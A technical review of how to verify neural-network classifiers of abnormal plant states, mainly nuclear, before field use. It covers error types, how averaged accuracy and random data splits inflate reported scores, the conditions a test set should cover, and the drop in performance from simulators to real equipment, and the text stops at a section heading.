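# Verifying neural-network classifiers of abnormal plant conditions before field use

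## What an abnormal-state classifier does and what must be shown before it is used

Large process plants, such as nuclear power stations and chemical works, operate normally nearly all the time. Occasionally a component fails and puts the plant in an abnormal state, which is less severe than an accident but which operators must diagnose and correct. An abnormal-state classifier is a computer model, now usually a neural network, that takes in the plant's sensor signals and assigns them to one of a fixed list of conditions, such as "normal" or "steam generator tube leak". It is meant to help operators find the cause sooner. Because real failures are rare, engineers train and test these models mostly on simulated ones. Before installing one, a plant owner has to work out how well a good simulator score predicts performance in the real plant.

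### From a fault to a procedure

Cho and Lee (2022), in *Abnormal State Detection Model Using Deep One-Class Classification in Nuclear Power Plant*, illustrate the operators' task with a fault in a reactor's component cooling water system, a closed loop that carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. The pressure downstream of a cooling water pump changes and an alarm sounds. The pump may have stopped or the loop may be leaking, and either fault would lower the pressure, so operators have to check other readings to find the cause. A stopped pump draws no motor current, while a leak gradually drains the tank that keeps the loop full. Once operators have settled on a cause, they choose and carry out the matching abnormal operating procedure (AOP), a written set of corrective steps. Cho and Lee count both a misdiagnosis and a late response as human error.

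The APR1400, a South Korean pressurised water reactor of 1,400 megawatts, has 82 abnormal operating procedures (AOPs). Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis*, count 224 sub-procedures within them, one for each cause of a given kind of problem. For example, a fault in the charging water system, which feeds water into the reactor coolant loop, can come from a pump, a valve or a leaking line, and each has its own sub-procedure. Operators choose a sub-procedure by comparing the state of the plant with its entry conditions, which are the alarms and symptoms that should be present before they use it. This can be difficult with so many procedures, because many symptoms fit more than one. If the operators choose wrongly, the disturbance can grow until the reactor shuts down.

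Accidents are easier to tell apart than abnormal events. The same reactor has only seven emergency operating procedures. Lee, Lee and Lee (2021) note in *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis* that a few dozen key readings can identify most accidents. For abnormal events, they put the number of readings to watch at over a thousand.

A classifier can take over only part of the operators' job. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides that job into noticing the disturbance, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Diagnosis belongs to the first two steps, where the typical errors are missing an important alarm among many, trusting a faulty sensor and confusing one cause with another.

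### What goes in and what comes out

The network that Lee and colleagues built for the APR1400 is a good specimen because its workings are simple. Once a second it receives 1,004 plant readings: temperatures, pressures, flow rates, valve positions and so on. These come in different units, so the software first rescales each reading $X$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$X_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{X - X_{\min}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}}$$

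It then calculates how much each reading has changed over the previous five seconds. The current values fill one 32 × 32 grid (with 20 zeros as padding) and the changes fill another. The two grids together form one input to the model, called a sample. The model is a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that passes small filters over the grids to detect patterns.

The rescaling should be checked separately. Lee and colleagues took the minimum and maximum of each reading from the simulator's own formulas, so no simulated value can fall outside the range, but a real instrument's reading can. Engineers at the plant operator Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power ran into a related problem with choosing ranges, described in *Development of Convolutional Neural Networks to Diagnose Abnormal Status* (Kim, Choi and Moon, 2019). A reading that varies by 5% in normal operation and jumps by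 50% during a fault is useful, provided that the range makes the jump stand out. A reading that fluctuates but does not respond to the fault needs a range that suppresses the fluctuation.

At the other end, the network produces a raw score $x_i$ for each condition on its list, and a function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

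Suppose the raw scores are 3 for a pump trip, 1 for a leak and 0 for normal. Softmax converts them to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A display rule then shows the condition with the highest softmax value if that value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen shows "pump trip".

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so raw scores of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same 0.84. It therefore does not justify reading 0.84 as an 84% chance that the pump has tripped, and an event that resembles nothing in the training data can still produce a high score for one of the conditions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot answer "don't know", and they suggest scoring each condition separately between 0 and 1. If no condition scored above 0.5, the output would be "don't know"; if two did, the software would report two simultaneous faults. They left this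 for future work.

### Detection and diagnosis

An anomaly detector indicates only whether plant data look normal, while a classifier identifies the fault. Cho and Lee's 2022 model is a detector that uses a one-class method, which learns the pattern of a single kind of data and flags whatever departs from it. A detector can learn from ordinary plant records, which every plant has in bulk, but a classifier needs labelled examples of each fault it is meant to identify.

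When a detector flags a real pump failure, this shows that the failure disturbed the signals noticeably, but not whether a classifier would have labeled it a pump failure or a leak. Similarly, months of normal plant data can show how often a classifier raises false alarms, but they can't be used to test whether it identifies faults correctly because they contain none.

### Why the examples come from simulators

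Plants record a great deal of data and very little of it shows anything going wrong. Håkansson and Blackett (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, make this point and also report on the usual remedy. Of 76 nuclear machine-learning applications in one earlier survey, 67% used simulated data. (That count covers all sorts of applications, not just classifiers.)

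Data for classifiers usually come from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room and is used mainly to train operators. A researcher starts the simulator in normal operation, injects a malfunction such as a leaking valve and records the signals. Each run is a scenario with its own severity, speed of onset and starting condition. Lee and colleagues generated 300 scenarios for each of ten abnormal events and another 300 for normal operation. They divided each 30-second scenario into 25 samples, for a total of 82,500.

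A simulator can produce unlimited runs, but the scenarios used so far cover a limited range of conditions. All of those scenarios began at 100% power, and the ten events came from a plant with 82 AOPs. Kim and colleagues (2022) covered 19 AOPs, choosing cases whose symptoms the simulator could reproduce adequately. They discarded runs in which the reactor tripped within a minute, and runs in which no alarm sounded or no reading changed for a minute. These choices are sensible for building a dataset, but they exclude some of the fastest and slowest events, and early warning of slow events is one of the better reasons to want a classifier.

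Lee and colleagues call for tests on real plant data. This is sounder than their argument, in the same paper, that a model developed on their simulator can go into practice because the simulator meets the American standard for operator training. A simulator can be good enough to teach people how a leak develops without matching a thousand instrument readings closely enough for a neural network.

### Three errors and how to count them

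A classifier can make three kinds of error that matter to the plant. It can report "normal" during a fault (a missed event), report a fault during normal operation (a false alarm), or report the wrong fault (a wrong diagnosis). For example, one of the networks in Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled a simulated steam generator tube leak as a charging water fault. A detector cannot make a wrong diagnosis because it does not identify which fault has occurred.

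A confusion matrix lays all three out. Each row is a true condition and each column is what the model reported. The numbers here are invented, and they count samples:

| True condition | Reported normal | Reported pump trip | Reported leak | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 980 | 5 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Pump trip | 2 | 45 | 3 | 50 |
| Leak | 8 | 7 | 35 | 50 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. There are 10 missed events (2 + 8), 20 false alarms (5 + 15) and 10 wrong diagnoses (3 + 7). Three measures follow from the table:

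- **Recall** is the share of true cases of a condition that the model reports as that condition. For pump trips it is 45/50, or 90%; for leaks it is 35/50, or 70%.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's reports of a condition that are correct. The model reported 53 leaks and 35 were real, so precision for leaks is 66%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of normal samples that the model flags as abnormal: 20/1,000, or 2%.

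This model flagged 90 of the 100 abnormal samples as abnormal but identified the correct condition for only 80, so it would score better as a detector than as a classifier.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 96% here, but a model that always answered "normal" would score 91%. Lee and colleagues calculate accuracy for each condition separately, which can make a model look even better, because every non-leak sample that the model does not call a leak counts as correct for "leak". On the invented numbers, accuracy for leaks is 97%, although the model fails to identify 30% of them, so anyone given a single accuracy figure should ask for the matrix.

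Precision also depends on how common faults are in the test. If the same model, with the same error rates, processed 100,000 normal samples instead of 1,000, it would report about 1,500 false leaks alongside the 35 real ones, and precision for leaks would fall from 66% to about 2%. Recall and the false-positive rate would not change. Equal numbers of each condition, as in the test set Lee and colleagues used, are reasonable for training, but precision measured on such a set does not apply to a plant that is nearly always normal.

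Raising the display threshold removes some false alarms and wrong diagnoses but causes more missed events or more "don't know" answers. The right setting depends on what happens after the message appears.

### What the classifier is for

In its most limited role, the classifier gives operators advice alongside the existing alarms. Operators keep their alarms, procedures and habit of checking, so if the classifier misses an event, they are roughly where they would have been without it. The main dangers are false alarms and persuasive wrong diagnoses, so the evidence must concentrate on those.

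Once operators rely on the advice, for example because a plant has cut staff or rewritten its procedures around the tool, a missed event can delay the response. The owner then needs evidence that recall is adequate for every condition on the list and that operators can recognise a bad answer. If the software starts a response automatically, a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong action before anyone can catch it. The owner would then also have to show what the worst wrong action could do in every operating state in which the function is active.

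The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out a similar scale in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. Level 1 covers software that only offers insight, with no effect on plant safety or control. Level 2 covers recommendations that could affect safety or control but that a person vets and carries out. At level 3 the machine makes decisions under human supervision, and at level 4 it makes them without supervision. Under the plan, higher levels may need greater regulatory scrutiny. Even a classifier that only advises operators probably belongs at level 2, because the choice of AOP affects how they control the plant.

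The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A conventional reactor protection system is automatic because it acts when a reading crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines both when to act and what to do. A classifier that triggered a pre-written procedure would fall somewhere between the two, because only the trigger would be learned.

Cho and Lee's 2026 design is advisory. Operators can call up several candidate diagnoses with confidence levels and check them against AOP entry conditions, signs of faulty instruments and the time left before a reactor trip. This should make wrong diagnoses easier to catch, but Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators. Operators who have watched an advisory tool give the right answer fifty times may also stop checking it, so that it is no longer advisory in practice, even though nobody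 decided to change its role.

### Verification, validation and the claims to support

Engineers verify a classifier by checking whether the developers built it to specification, including whether the right sensor feeds each input, the scaling is correct, and the model reaches the required score on the specified tests. They validate it by checking whether it is fit for its real task. A classifier can pass every verification check and still fail validation if the specification relies on a simulator that differs from the plant.

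Machine-learning researchers use "validation" in a different sense from engineers, which causes confusion. Their validation data help them choose between versions of a model during development, and Håkansson and Blackett note that these data usually come from the same source as the training data. Kim and colleagues (2022) report cross-validation accuracy of about 99% for their classifiers, but every scenario came from the simulator, so the result is not validation against the plant in the engineering sense. The Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power engineers divided the work more usefully, using simulator data to test how many conditions the network covers and plant data to validate the result.

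Before a plant puts a classifier to use, then, its owner should be able to support these claims, with a strength of evidence that matches the role:

1. The installed software matches its specification, including sensor connections, scaling, timing and thresholds.
2. The classifier identifies each listed condition with adequate recall and precision in simulator scenarios that played no part in its development.
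3. The simulator reproduces the relevant signals closely enough for those results to mean something at this plant.
4. On real plant data the false-positive rate stays acceptable across ordinary changes in operation, and the classifier gives the right names for whatever real faults are available.
5. Faced with an event that is not on its list, the classifier abstains, meaning that it answers "don't know" instead of picking the nearest name.
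6. A failed or drifting sensor does not produce a confident wrong diagnosis.
7. The message arrives early enough for operators to use it.
8. Operators diagnose at least as well with the classifier as without it, including on the occasions when it is wrong.
9. Someone will notice if performance declines after the plant, its instruments or the software changes.

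## Measuring accuracy on simulator data

In 2021 Lee and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 99.95% for their APR1400 classifier. Their paper gives enough detail for a reader to check the score, and researchers were still using the same two-channel design in 2024. The score is correct by the paper's definition, but it overstates how often the network was right, and the test was probably easier than Lee and colleagues believed.

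### Recalculating the 99.95%

Lee and colleagues set aside 8,250 of their 82,500 samples (10%) for the final test, with 750 for each of the 11 conditions (normal operation and ten abnormal events). They used the remaining 90% to choose between 12 versions of the network and to train it.

The paper gives precision and recall for each condition but no confusion matrix. A reader can still reconstruct most of the matrix. The counts in the right-hand column were reconstructed this way and do not appear in the paper.

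| True condition | Published recall | Samples missed, of 750 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steam generator tube leak | 99.33% | 5 |
| Reactor makeup water valve fault | 99.07% | 7 |
| Circulating water fault | 99.60% | 3 |
| Reactor coolant pump fault | 99.20% | 6 |
| Each of the other seven, including normal | 100% | 0 |

The network therefore got 21 of 8,250 samples wrong, and its plain accuracy was 99.75%.

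Precision shows which conditions the network reported wrongly. Only two conditions had a precision below 100%: normal operation (97.91%) and the charging water fault (99.34%). For normal operation, 750 correct reports plus $x$ wrong ones must satisfy $750/(750+x) = 0.9791$, which gives $x = 16$. The same calculation gives 5 for charging water, and these 21 wrong reports account for all the errors. The network called a fault normal in 16 cases, named the wrong fault in five, and raised no false alarms. Most of the few errors were therefore missed events, which cannot be seen from the overall accuracy figure alone.

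The published 99.95% is the average of the 11 separate accuracies, one for each condition. A tube leak that the network calls normal counts as an error for those two conditions and as a correct answer for the other nine, so each wrong answer costs only two errors in 11 judgements. If $A$ is plain accuracy and $L$ is the number of conditions, then

$$\text{averaged accuracy} = 1 - \frac{2(1-A)}{L}$$

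With $A = 0.99745$ and $L = 11$, the formula gives 0.9995, the published figure. A network that always answered "normal" would be right for 9% of this test set and would score 83.5%. The formula also overstates accuracy more as the number of conditions grows. With 83 conditions (normal operation plus one for each of the plant's 82 abnormal operating procedures), a network that got 30% of samples wrong would score 99.3%.

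For the best network the difference between 99.95% and 99.75% hardly matters. It matters a great deal for the weaker models in the same paper. Because the conditions are equally common in the test set, plain accuracy equals the average recall, which Lee and colleagues did report:

| Model | Published overall accuracy | Samples named correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-channel convolutional network | 99.95% | 99.75% |
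| Recurrent network on compressed inputs | 99.88% | 99.36% |
| One-channel convolutional network | 98.01% | 89.08% |
| Support vector machine, trained on a tenth of the data | 96.07% | 78.40% |
| Plain neural network | 95.98% | 77.89% |

The plain neural network has a published accuracy of 96% but misclassified more than 20% of samples. Anyone comparing accuracies from two papers should first check that both used the same formula.

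### Samples from one scenario on both sides of the split

A test should measure how well the classifier performs on scenarios that are not in its training data. If the training data contain part of a test scenario, a problem known in machine learning as leakage, the classifier can score well by recognising the scenario instead of the fault.

Lee and colleagues describe drawing their test samples at random from the whole dataset. With 25 samples per scenario, a random 10% draw splits about 93% of scenarios between the test data and the rest ($1 - 0.9^{25}$). About 98% of test samples have a neighbour from the same scenario, one second earlier or later, in the data that the developers used to build the network. In a slow leak, most readings barely change in a second. Samples five seconds apart also share raw data, because each sample includes the change over the previous five seconds. For example,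 the samples for seconds 20 and 25 both use the readings from second 20.

As described, the procedure doesn't show how the model performs in scenarios absent from its training data, although Lee and colleagues write that it does. They may have held out whole scenarios and described the procedure loosely, since 30 whole scenarios also come to exactly 750 samples per condition, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

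Drawing test samples at random also leaves only two or three from a typical scenario, so nobody can work out how long the network took to recognise the fault or whether its answer switched back and forth. The 16 samples that the network called normal could come from 16 scenarios in which it was a second late, or from a few in which it missed the fault for most of the recording, and an operator would want to know which. Late recognition is the more likely explanation, because the faults in this dataset build up over 10 to 30 seconds and some are very mild.

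### How far scores fall after a proper split

The best measurement of leakage comes from bearings, which are much simpler than a plant. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that identify bearing faults from vibration recordings made on real test rigs. A random split puts pieces of one recording, or several recordings of one bearing, in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then learn to recognize each bearing by its vibration and recall its label.

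Earlier researchers had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when they tested on new bearings. But keeping bearings back for the test also left fewer to train on, which alone could have lowered the score. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network once and scoring it on different test sets.

Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The network scores each type of fault separately, and AUROC is the chance that a random sample with a given fault scores higher for that fault than a random sample without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier gives 100%. The ranges below cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network, and each figure is an average over the fault types.

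| Source of recordings | New bearings | Training bearings in a new condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | 99.9–100% |
| Paderborn University | 54–77% | 87–92% | 98.6–100% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 63–64% | 99.8–100% | 100% |

For the Ottawa recordings, "new condition" means a more severe stage of the fault, and only some of the test samples came from training bearings. For the other two sets, it means a different load or speed. In the worst case, the Paderborn network that received the raw time signal scored 98.6% on parts of its training recordings held out for testing but 54% on new bearings, barely better than guessing.

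Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues built an artificial example in which the best possible accuracy was 90.3%. A logistic regression model scored higher than that when tested on bearings it had trained on, which is impossible without memorising. A small decision tree scored lower than the logistic regression in this leaky test but higher on new bearings, once the training set contained at least four bearings.

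They also checked how researchers split their data. Of 18 papers from 2025, eight split at random, nine split by operating condition and one did not explain its method. Nearly all reported accuracy above 97%. Some developers take precautions. *FISHER* (2025), which presents a model for industrial signals, keeps all segments from one channel of a recording on the same side of the split in its fault-diagnosis benchmark, because random splitting would push scores above 99% and make models hard to compare.

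Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*. They trained one network design to identify the stage of wear in a bearing that ran to failure on a test rig. It scored 99.9% when they split overlapping windows of the recording at random between training and testing. It averaged 30%, with training runs ranging from 20% to 60%, when they first cut the recording into separate blocks and assigned whole blocks to training or testing.

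Leakage does not account for all 70 points, because the network also failed to learn the task from so little data. Nobody had measured when the bearing began to fail, so the researchers defined the three stages by position in the recording, counting the first 55% as healthy, the next 25% as the second stage and the rest as the third. A model that always predicted "healthy" would probably have beaten the network's 30%. The experiment does prove that a random split can produce 99.9% accuracy for a network that has learned nothing useful.

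The bearing results probably do not carry over fully to the APR1400 study. Each bearing has its own physical signature, and the rigs had few bearings. The APR1400 scenarios all came from one simulated plant, and with 300 scenarios per event, a new one would usually be close to several in the training set. The network might well have scored above 95% on whole unseen scenarios, but confirming this would require testing it on them.

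### Splitting by scenario, severity and starting condition

Preventing leakage takes some bookkeeping and little else:

1. Give each simulator run an identifier before cutting it into samples. Every sample keeps the identifier, and so does every copy of the run with added noise.
2. Assign whole runs to training, tuning or testing.
3. Work out scaling ranges and any other preprocessing from the training runs alone.
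4. Use the tuning runs to choose between versions of the model, and use the test runs once, at the end.

*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) is about a fast substitute for an accident simulation, not a classifier, but its three-sentence description of such a split is clear enough for a reader to judge the effects. It keeps 1,100 whole scenarios out of 11,000 simulated accidents for the final test. It splits the windows from the other 9,900 at random into training and tuning data, and states that the tuning data therefore overlap with the training scenarios. This overlap could lead to choosing a model that memorises, but it does not inflate the final score.

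Testing on randomly held-out scenarios measures only how the classifier handles new runs under familiar conditions, which is the easiest case. If the training set has tube leaks at severities of 39% and 41% of the simulator's range, a test at 40% requires little generalization. To measure performance between or beyond the severities in the training set, developers have to hold out a whole band, such as everything from 20% to 30% or everything below 2%. The lowest band matters most in practice because mild faults look most like normal operation and give operators the most time to act on a warning.

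The classifier also needs testing on starting conditions that were left out of training. For example, a developer can train on scenarios that begin at 50% and 100% power and test on scenarios that begin at 75%. If recall barely drops, the classifier can probably handle power levels that nobody simulated. If recall drops sharply, the developer needs runs at many more levels, and the plant may have to switch the classifier off at power levels the runs don't cover. After these tests, it makes sense to retrain on all the conditions, but this produces a new model, which needs its own unseen scenarios for the final score.

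The choice of which unit to hold out also needs thought. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) held out whole recording files to test classifiers that distinguish power-grid faults from cyber-attacks. None of the models exceeded 0.45 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the conditions (1 is perfect). Every file contains the same 37 scenarios, so the split did not test any new type of scenario. Scores were also low because some of the attacks imitate genuine faults by design, which makes the two hard to tell apart under any split.

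A developer who already has a model from a random split can use the method of Vieira and colleagues to measure how much leakage inflates accuracy. For a dataset like the APR1400 one, this would mean training a network on 270 scenarios per condition, holding back a few samples from each scenario. The developer would then test that network on the held-back samples and on the 30 scenarios left out of training. The difference between the two accuracy scores measures the inflation, and no new simulator runs are needed.

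Results should count scenarios as well as samples. Vieira and colleagues noticed that their performance curves rose in steps, because up to 240 test segments came from 24 recordings and segments from the same recording got similar scores. Similarly, 750 test samples from 30 scenarios are closer to 30 pieces of evidence than to 750. A scenario might count as correct if the right name appears within a set time and stays on the screen. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses the simulation run as its unit of evaluation for the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. Its confirmation test has 150 runs, 25 for each of six conditions.

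### What the test set has to cover

Even with a clean split, testing on simulator data can't show how a network handles conditions that the simulator never produced. Lee and colleagues varied severity from 0.5% to 95% of the simulator's range. In a further test, their network distinguished 18 separate causes within the ten events, with similar success. They varied very little else. Every scenario began at full power, contained at most one event and ended after 30 seconds.

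Lee and colleagues ran the trained network on new scenarios lasting three minutes. In the three faults they plotted, the network named the right event throughout. In the normal run, it confused normal operation with a reactor coolant pump fault between 50 and 75 seconds. They suspect this happened because the training data stop at 30 seconds. They also warn that the network may report a fault when the plant is running normally below full power.

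The main test produced no false alarms, but its 750 normal samples may all represent much the same situation, which casts doubt on that result. Two tube leak scenarios can differ in severity and speed, but a steady run at full power has neither, and Lee and colleagues do not describe any other differences between their 300 normal scenarios.

The table restates these gaps as a checklist for a test set. The right-hand column is a proposal, which the plant should narrow to the conditions in which it will use the classifier.

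| What varies in a plant | APR1400 test of 2021 | What a test set for plant use should include |
|---|---|---|
| Power level | 100% at the start | Every level of intended use, plus start-up and shutdown if the classifier stays on |
| Time since onset | First 30 seconds | From onset until operators would have finished their own diagnosis |
| Speed of onset | Ramps of 10–30 seconds | Sudden failures, and drifts over minutes and hours |
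| Severity | 0.5–95% of the simulator's range | The same spread, with recall reported separately for mild faults |
| Events | Ten, from a plant with 82 procedures | Every condition on the classifier's list, with its main causes |
| Combinations | One event at a time | Plausible pairs, and faults while other equipment is out for maintenance |
| Normal operation | Runs from steady full power | Power changes, pump switchovers and routine equipment tests |
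| Noise | None described | Fluctuations of the size that the plant's instruments show |
| Operator actions | None described | Typical first responses, which change the readings |

Developers can make a test easier by leaving out fault severities that are hard to classify, often for good reasons. For example, *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a simulated pump with ten severity levels for each fault. It samples levels 5 and 6 for cylinder leaks, 3 and 4 for blocked inlets, and 7 to 9 for bearing friction, so that the faults differ in difficulty but can still be distinguished from a healthy pump. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing training methods, but a high score on these data would not show how well a classifier detects a leak at level 2. The same caution applies to any nuclear dataset whose severity ranges are unpublished.

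Simulator data can cover more conditions without more runs. Four power levels, five severities and three speeds of onset make 60 combinations per event. Lee and colleagues ran 300 scenarios for each event, which would have been enough to run every combination five times. The runs would have to last longer than 30 seconds, so they would take more simulator time. The number of runs needed for each combination depends on the required recall and how confident the plant's staff need to be that the classifier achieves it.

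### Simulator scores since 2024

Scores on nuclear simulators are still mostly high, and the way researchers separate their test data still matters more than the last percentage point.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power one-two circuit*, trained a classifier on 16 faults in a full-scope simulator of the AP1000, an American reactor design. They covered three power levels (10%, 50% and 100%), a clear improvement on the 2021 study. Accuracy was between 95% and 98%, depending on whether the network had to name the affected circuit, system or component. They recorded one sample a second for 20 minutes and collected 57,600 samples. This is exactly the number produced by running each of the 16 faults once at each power level, so the dataset almost certainly contains only those 48 runs. They split the samples 8:1:1. With so few runs, most or all of the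 test samples must have come from runs that the network had trained on, and no fault can have been simulated at more than one severity at the same power level.

Chen and colleagues also caution that their 10,725 parameters overlap, which may give the network extra information. An input can reveal the answer, as in the medical models mentioned by Vieira and colleagues, which predicted high blood pressure from the patient's blood-pressure drugs. Similarly, a simulator might export an internal variable that identifies the failed component but that no plant instrument measures. Developers should check every input against the list of signals the real plant can supply.

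*Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that distinguishes normal operation from three accidents on a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese reactor. Each accident was simulated with 20 break sizes, all at full power. The classifier scored 98.8%, but accidents are easier to tell apart than abnormal states. Fang and colleagues correctly split their data in the ratio 6:2:2 before cutting them into windows, but they do not state whether they kept each run within one part of the split. A more definite problem is that they used accuracy on the test data to search for the best settings. The reported score partly reflects that selection, and a fresh set of runs would probably give a lower one.

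The most discouraging nuclear result comes from a network closely related to the 2021 one. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, applied the two-channel design to 15 abnormal states on a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor. They simulated 735 runs for training and a separate 735 for testing. Accuracy was 85.76%, with 5,755 wrong diagnoses.

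The separate runs are unlikely to explain most of that drop. Shin and Lee added 1% random noise to half of the training data and 5% to all of the test data, and the noisier readings are probably the main cause. The simulator, the inputs and the list of events also differed from those in the 2021 study. The result shows that this type of network can go from nearly perfect accuracy to one error in seven even when all the test data come from a simulator.

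Shin and Lee also trained a second model to flag diagnoses for which the network had relied on unusual inputs. It flagged 88% of the wrong diagnoses and 3% of the correct ones. Their results imply that if the flagged diagnoses were withheld, about 98% of the rest would be right, but 15% of samples would get no answer.

Outside the nuclear field, Shamim and colleagues also tested their 2026 network on simulated wear in jet engines, where it identified which of four stages of wear an engine was in with 84.1% accuracy. They kept separate blocks of data for the test, but blocks from the same engine, of which there were 100, could appear in both the training and test sets, so some leakage remains. On the other hand, the stages are cut-off points on a gradual decline, so any model will make mistakes near the boundaries.

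| Study | Conditions to distinguish | How the test data were kept apart | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lee and colleagues, APR1400 | Normal and 10 abnormal events | Random 10% of samples | 99.75% |
| Chen and colleagues, AP1000 | 16 faults at three power levels | Samples split 8:1:1, probably within 48 runs | 95–98% |
| Fang and colleagues, CPR1000 | Normal and 3 accidents | Split 6:2:2, with test data also used for tuning | 98.8% |
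| Shin and Lee, generic reactor | 15 abnormal states | Separate runs with more noise | 85.8% |
| Shamim and colleagues, jet engines | 4 stages of wear | Separate blocks, engines shared | 84.1% |

The five classifiers in the table can't be ranked by their scores because their tasks differ too much. None of the three nuclear studies above 95% reports a score on whole scenarios that were not used in development. A plant owner should request that score first, broken down by condition and severity, along with the confusion matrix.

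## How much performance drops on real equipment

Two studies from 2026 come closest to measuring how much performance drops between a simulator and real equipment. Both tested anomaly detectors, not classifiers, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, and on real equipment of a different kind. Both found worse results on the real equipment, but they disagree about whether deep neural networks or older statistical methods do better on real data.

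### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Chemical companies rarely publish plant data, so in 1993 Downs and Vogel published a model of an imaginary plant. Researchers have tested new detection methods on this model for three decades. The plant uses a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper to turn four reactants into two products. *Three-layer Approach to Detect Anomalies in Industrial Environments based on Machine Learning* (2020) describes a common version of the model's data, with 52 signals and 21 faults, some abrupt and some gradual.

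They usually report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. A detector with 90% precision and 30% recall scores only 0.45, because F1 is low unless both are high. F1 also depends on how common anomalies are in the test. A detector that flags every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the anomalous share $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. If 80% of the test samples are anomalous, this useless detector scores 0.89.

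High scores on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark are easy to get. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, compared 27 detectors, and all of them scored between 0.907 and 0.970. An untrained network, included as a baseline, scored 0.9333, as did seven of the trained detectors. Eight scores are unlikely to match to four decimal places unless the detectors gave nearly the same output, and the simplest explanation is that they flagged nearly everything.

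*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) lists several weaknesses of the Tennessee Eastman benchmark. Each fault persists through the whole test run, which makes it easy to notice. The simulated plant has a single operating point, whereas real plants change load and product. Its control system is simpler than those in industry, and years of tuning on the same few faults have probably inflated the scores. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann et al., 2025) adds that the benchmark's data are essentially deterministic, with artificial noise on top.

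### Thirty detectors on a pilot distillation plant

Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 deep networks and four classical methods, on the Tennessee Eastman process and on data from a pilot plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant separates liquids by distillation and can produce five tonnes a year. The researchers recorded its 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds. The plant's three datasets come from runs with plain water, runs with a mixture of n-butanol and water, and the purification of OME, a fuel additive.

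Some of the faults in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies* occurred naturally, but Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues caused many themselves. To imitate a blocked feed pipe, they partly closed a valve and reopened it when the liquid in the reboiler, the heater at the bottom of the column, fell too low. To imitate a faulty level sensor, they loosened the pipes leading to it.

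Every detector went through the same preparation, tuning and scoring. The average F1 was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman process and 0.532 on the pilot plant. The right-hand column below is calculated from the formula above and does not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | Anomalous share of test samples | Average F1 | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 |
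| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 |

On the butanol data, flagging everything would give a standard F1 score of 0.58. The average detector scored below that, and only eight of the 30 scored above it. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 for time series, which gives partial credit when a flagged period overlaps a real anomaly and lowers the score when one flagged period spans several anomalies. Flagging everything would therefore probably score lower on their version. Even so, the real-data results look worse against this baseline than against the Tennessee Eastman scores.

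The study's second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), supports the same conclusion. AUPRC summarises precision over all possible thresholds, and under the ordinary definition, random scoring gives a value equal to the share of anomalous samples. The average AUPRC was 0.376 on the butanol data, where 41% of samples were anomalous, and 0.216 on the water data, where 25% were. The detectors did clearly better than chance only on the OME data, where the average was 0.491.

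The best F1 on real data, 0.718, would still mean many false alarms. If its precision and recall were equal, counted sample by sample, the detector would wrongly flag about 16% of normal samples. The score also rests on little evidence, because the OME data contain only three runs with anomalies, and all three datasets together contain 17.

A high rank on the benchmark, the Tennessee Eastman process, did not reliably predict a high rank on the plant. In the method-by-method scores in the paper's *Supporting Information*, the network LSTM-2S2-P came 28th of 30 on the benchmark, first on both water and butanol, and 28th again on OME. LSTM-VAE came first on both the benchmark and OME but 23rd on butanol.

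### Why the scores fell

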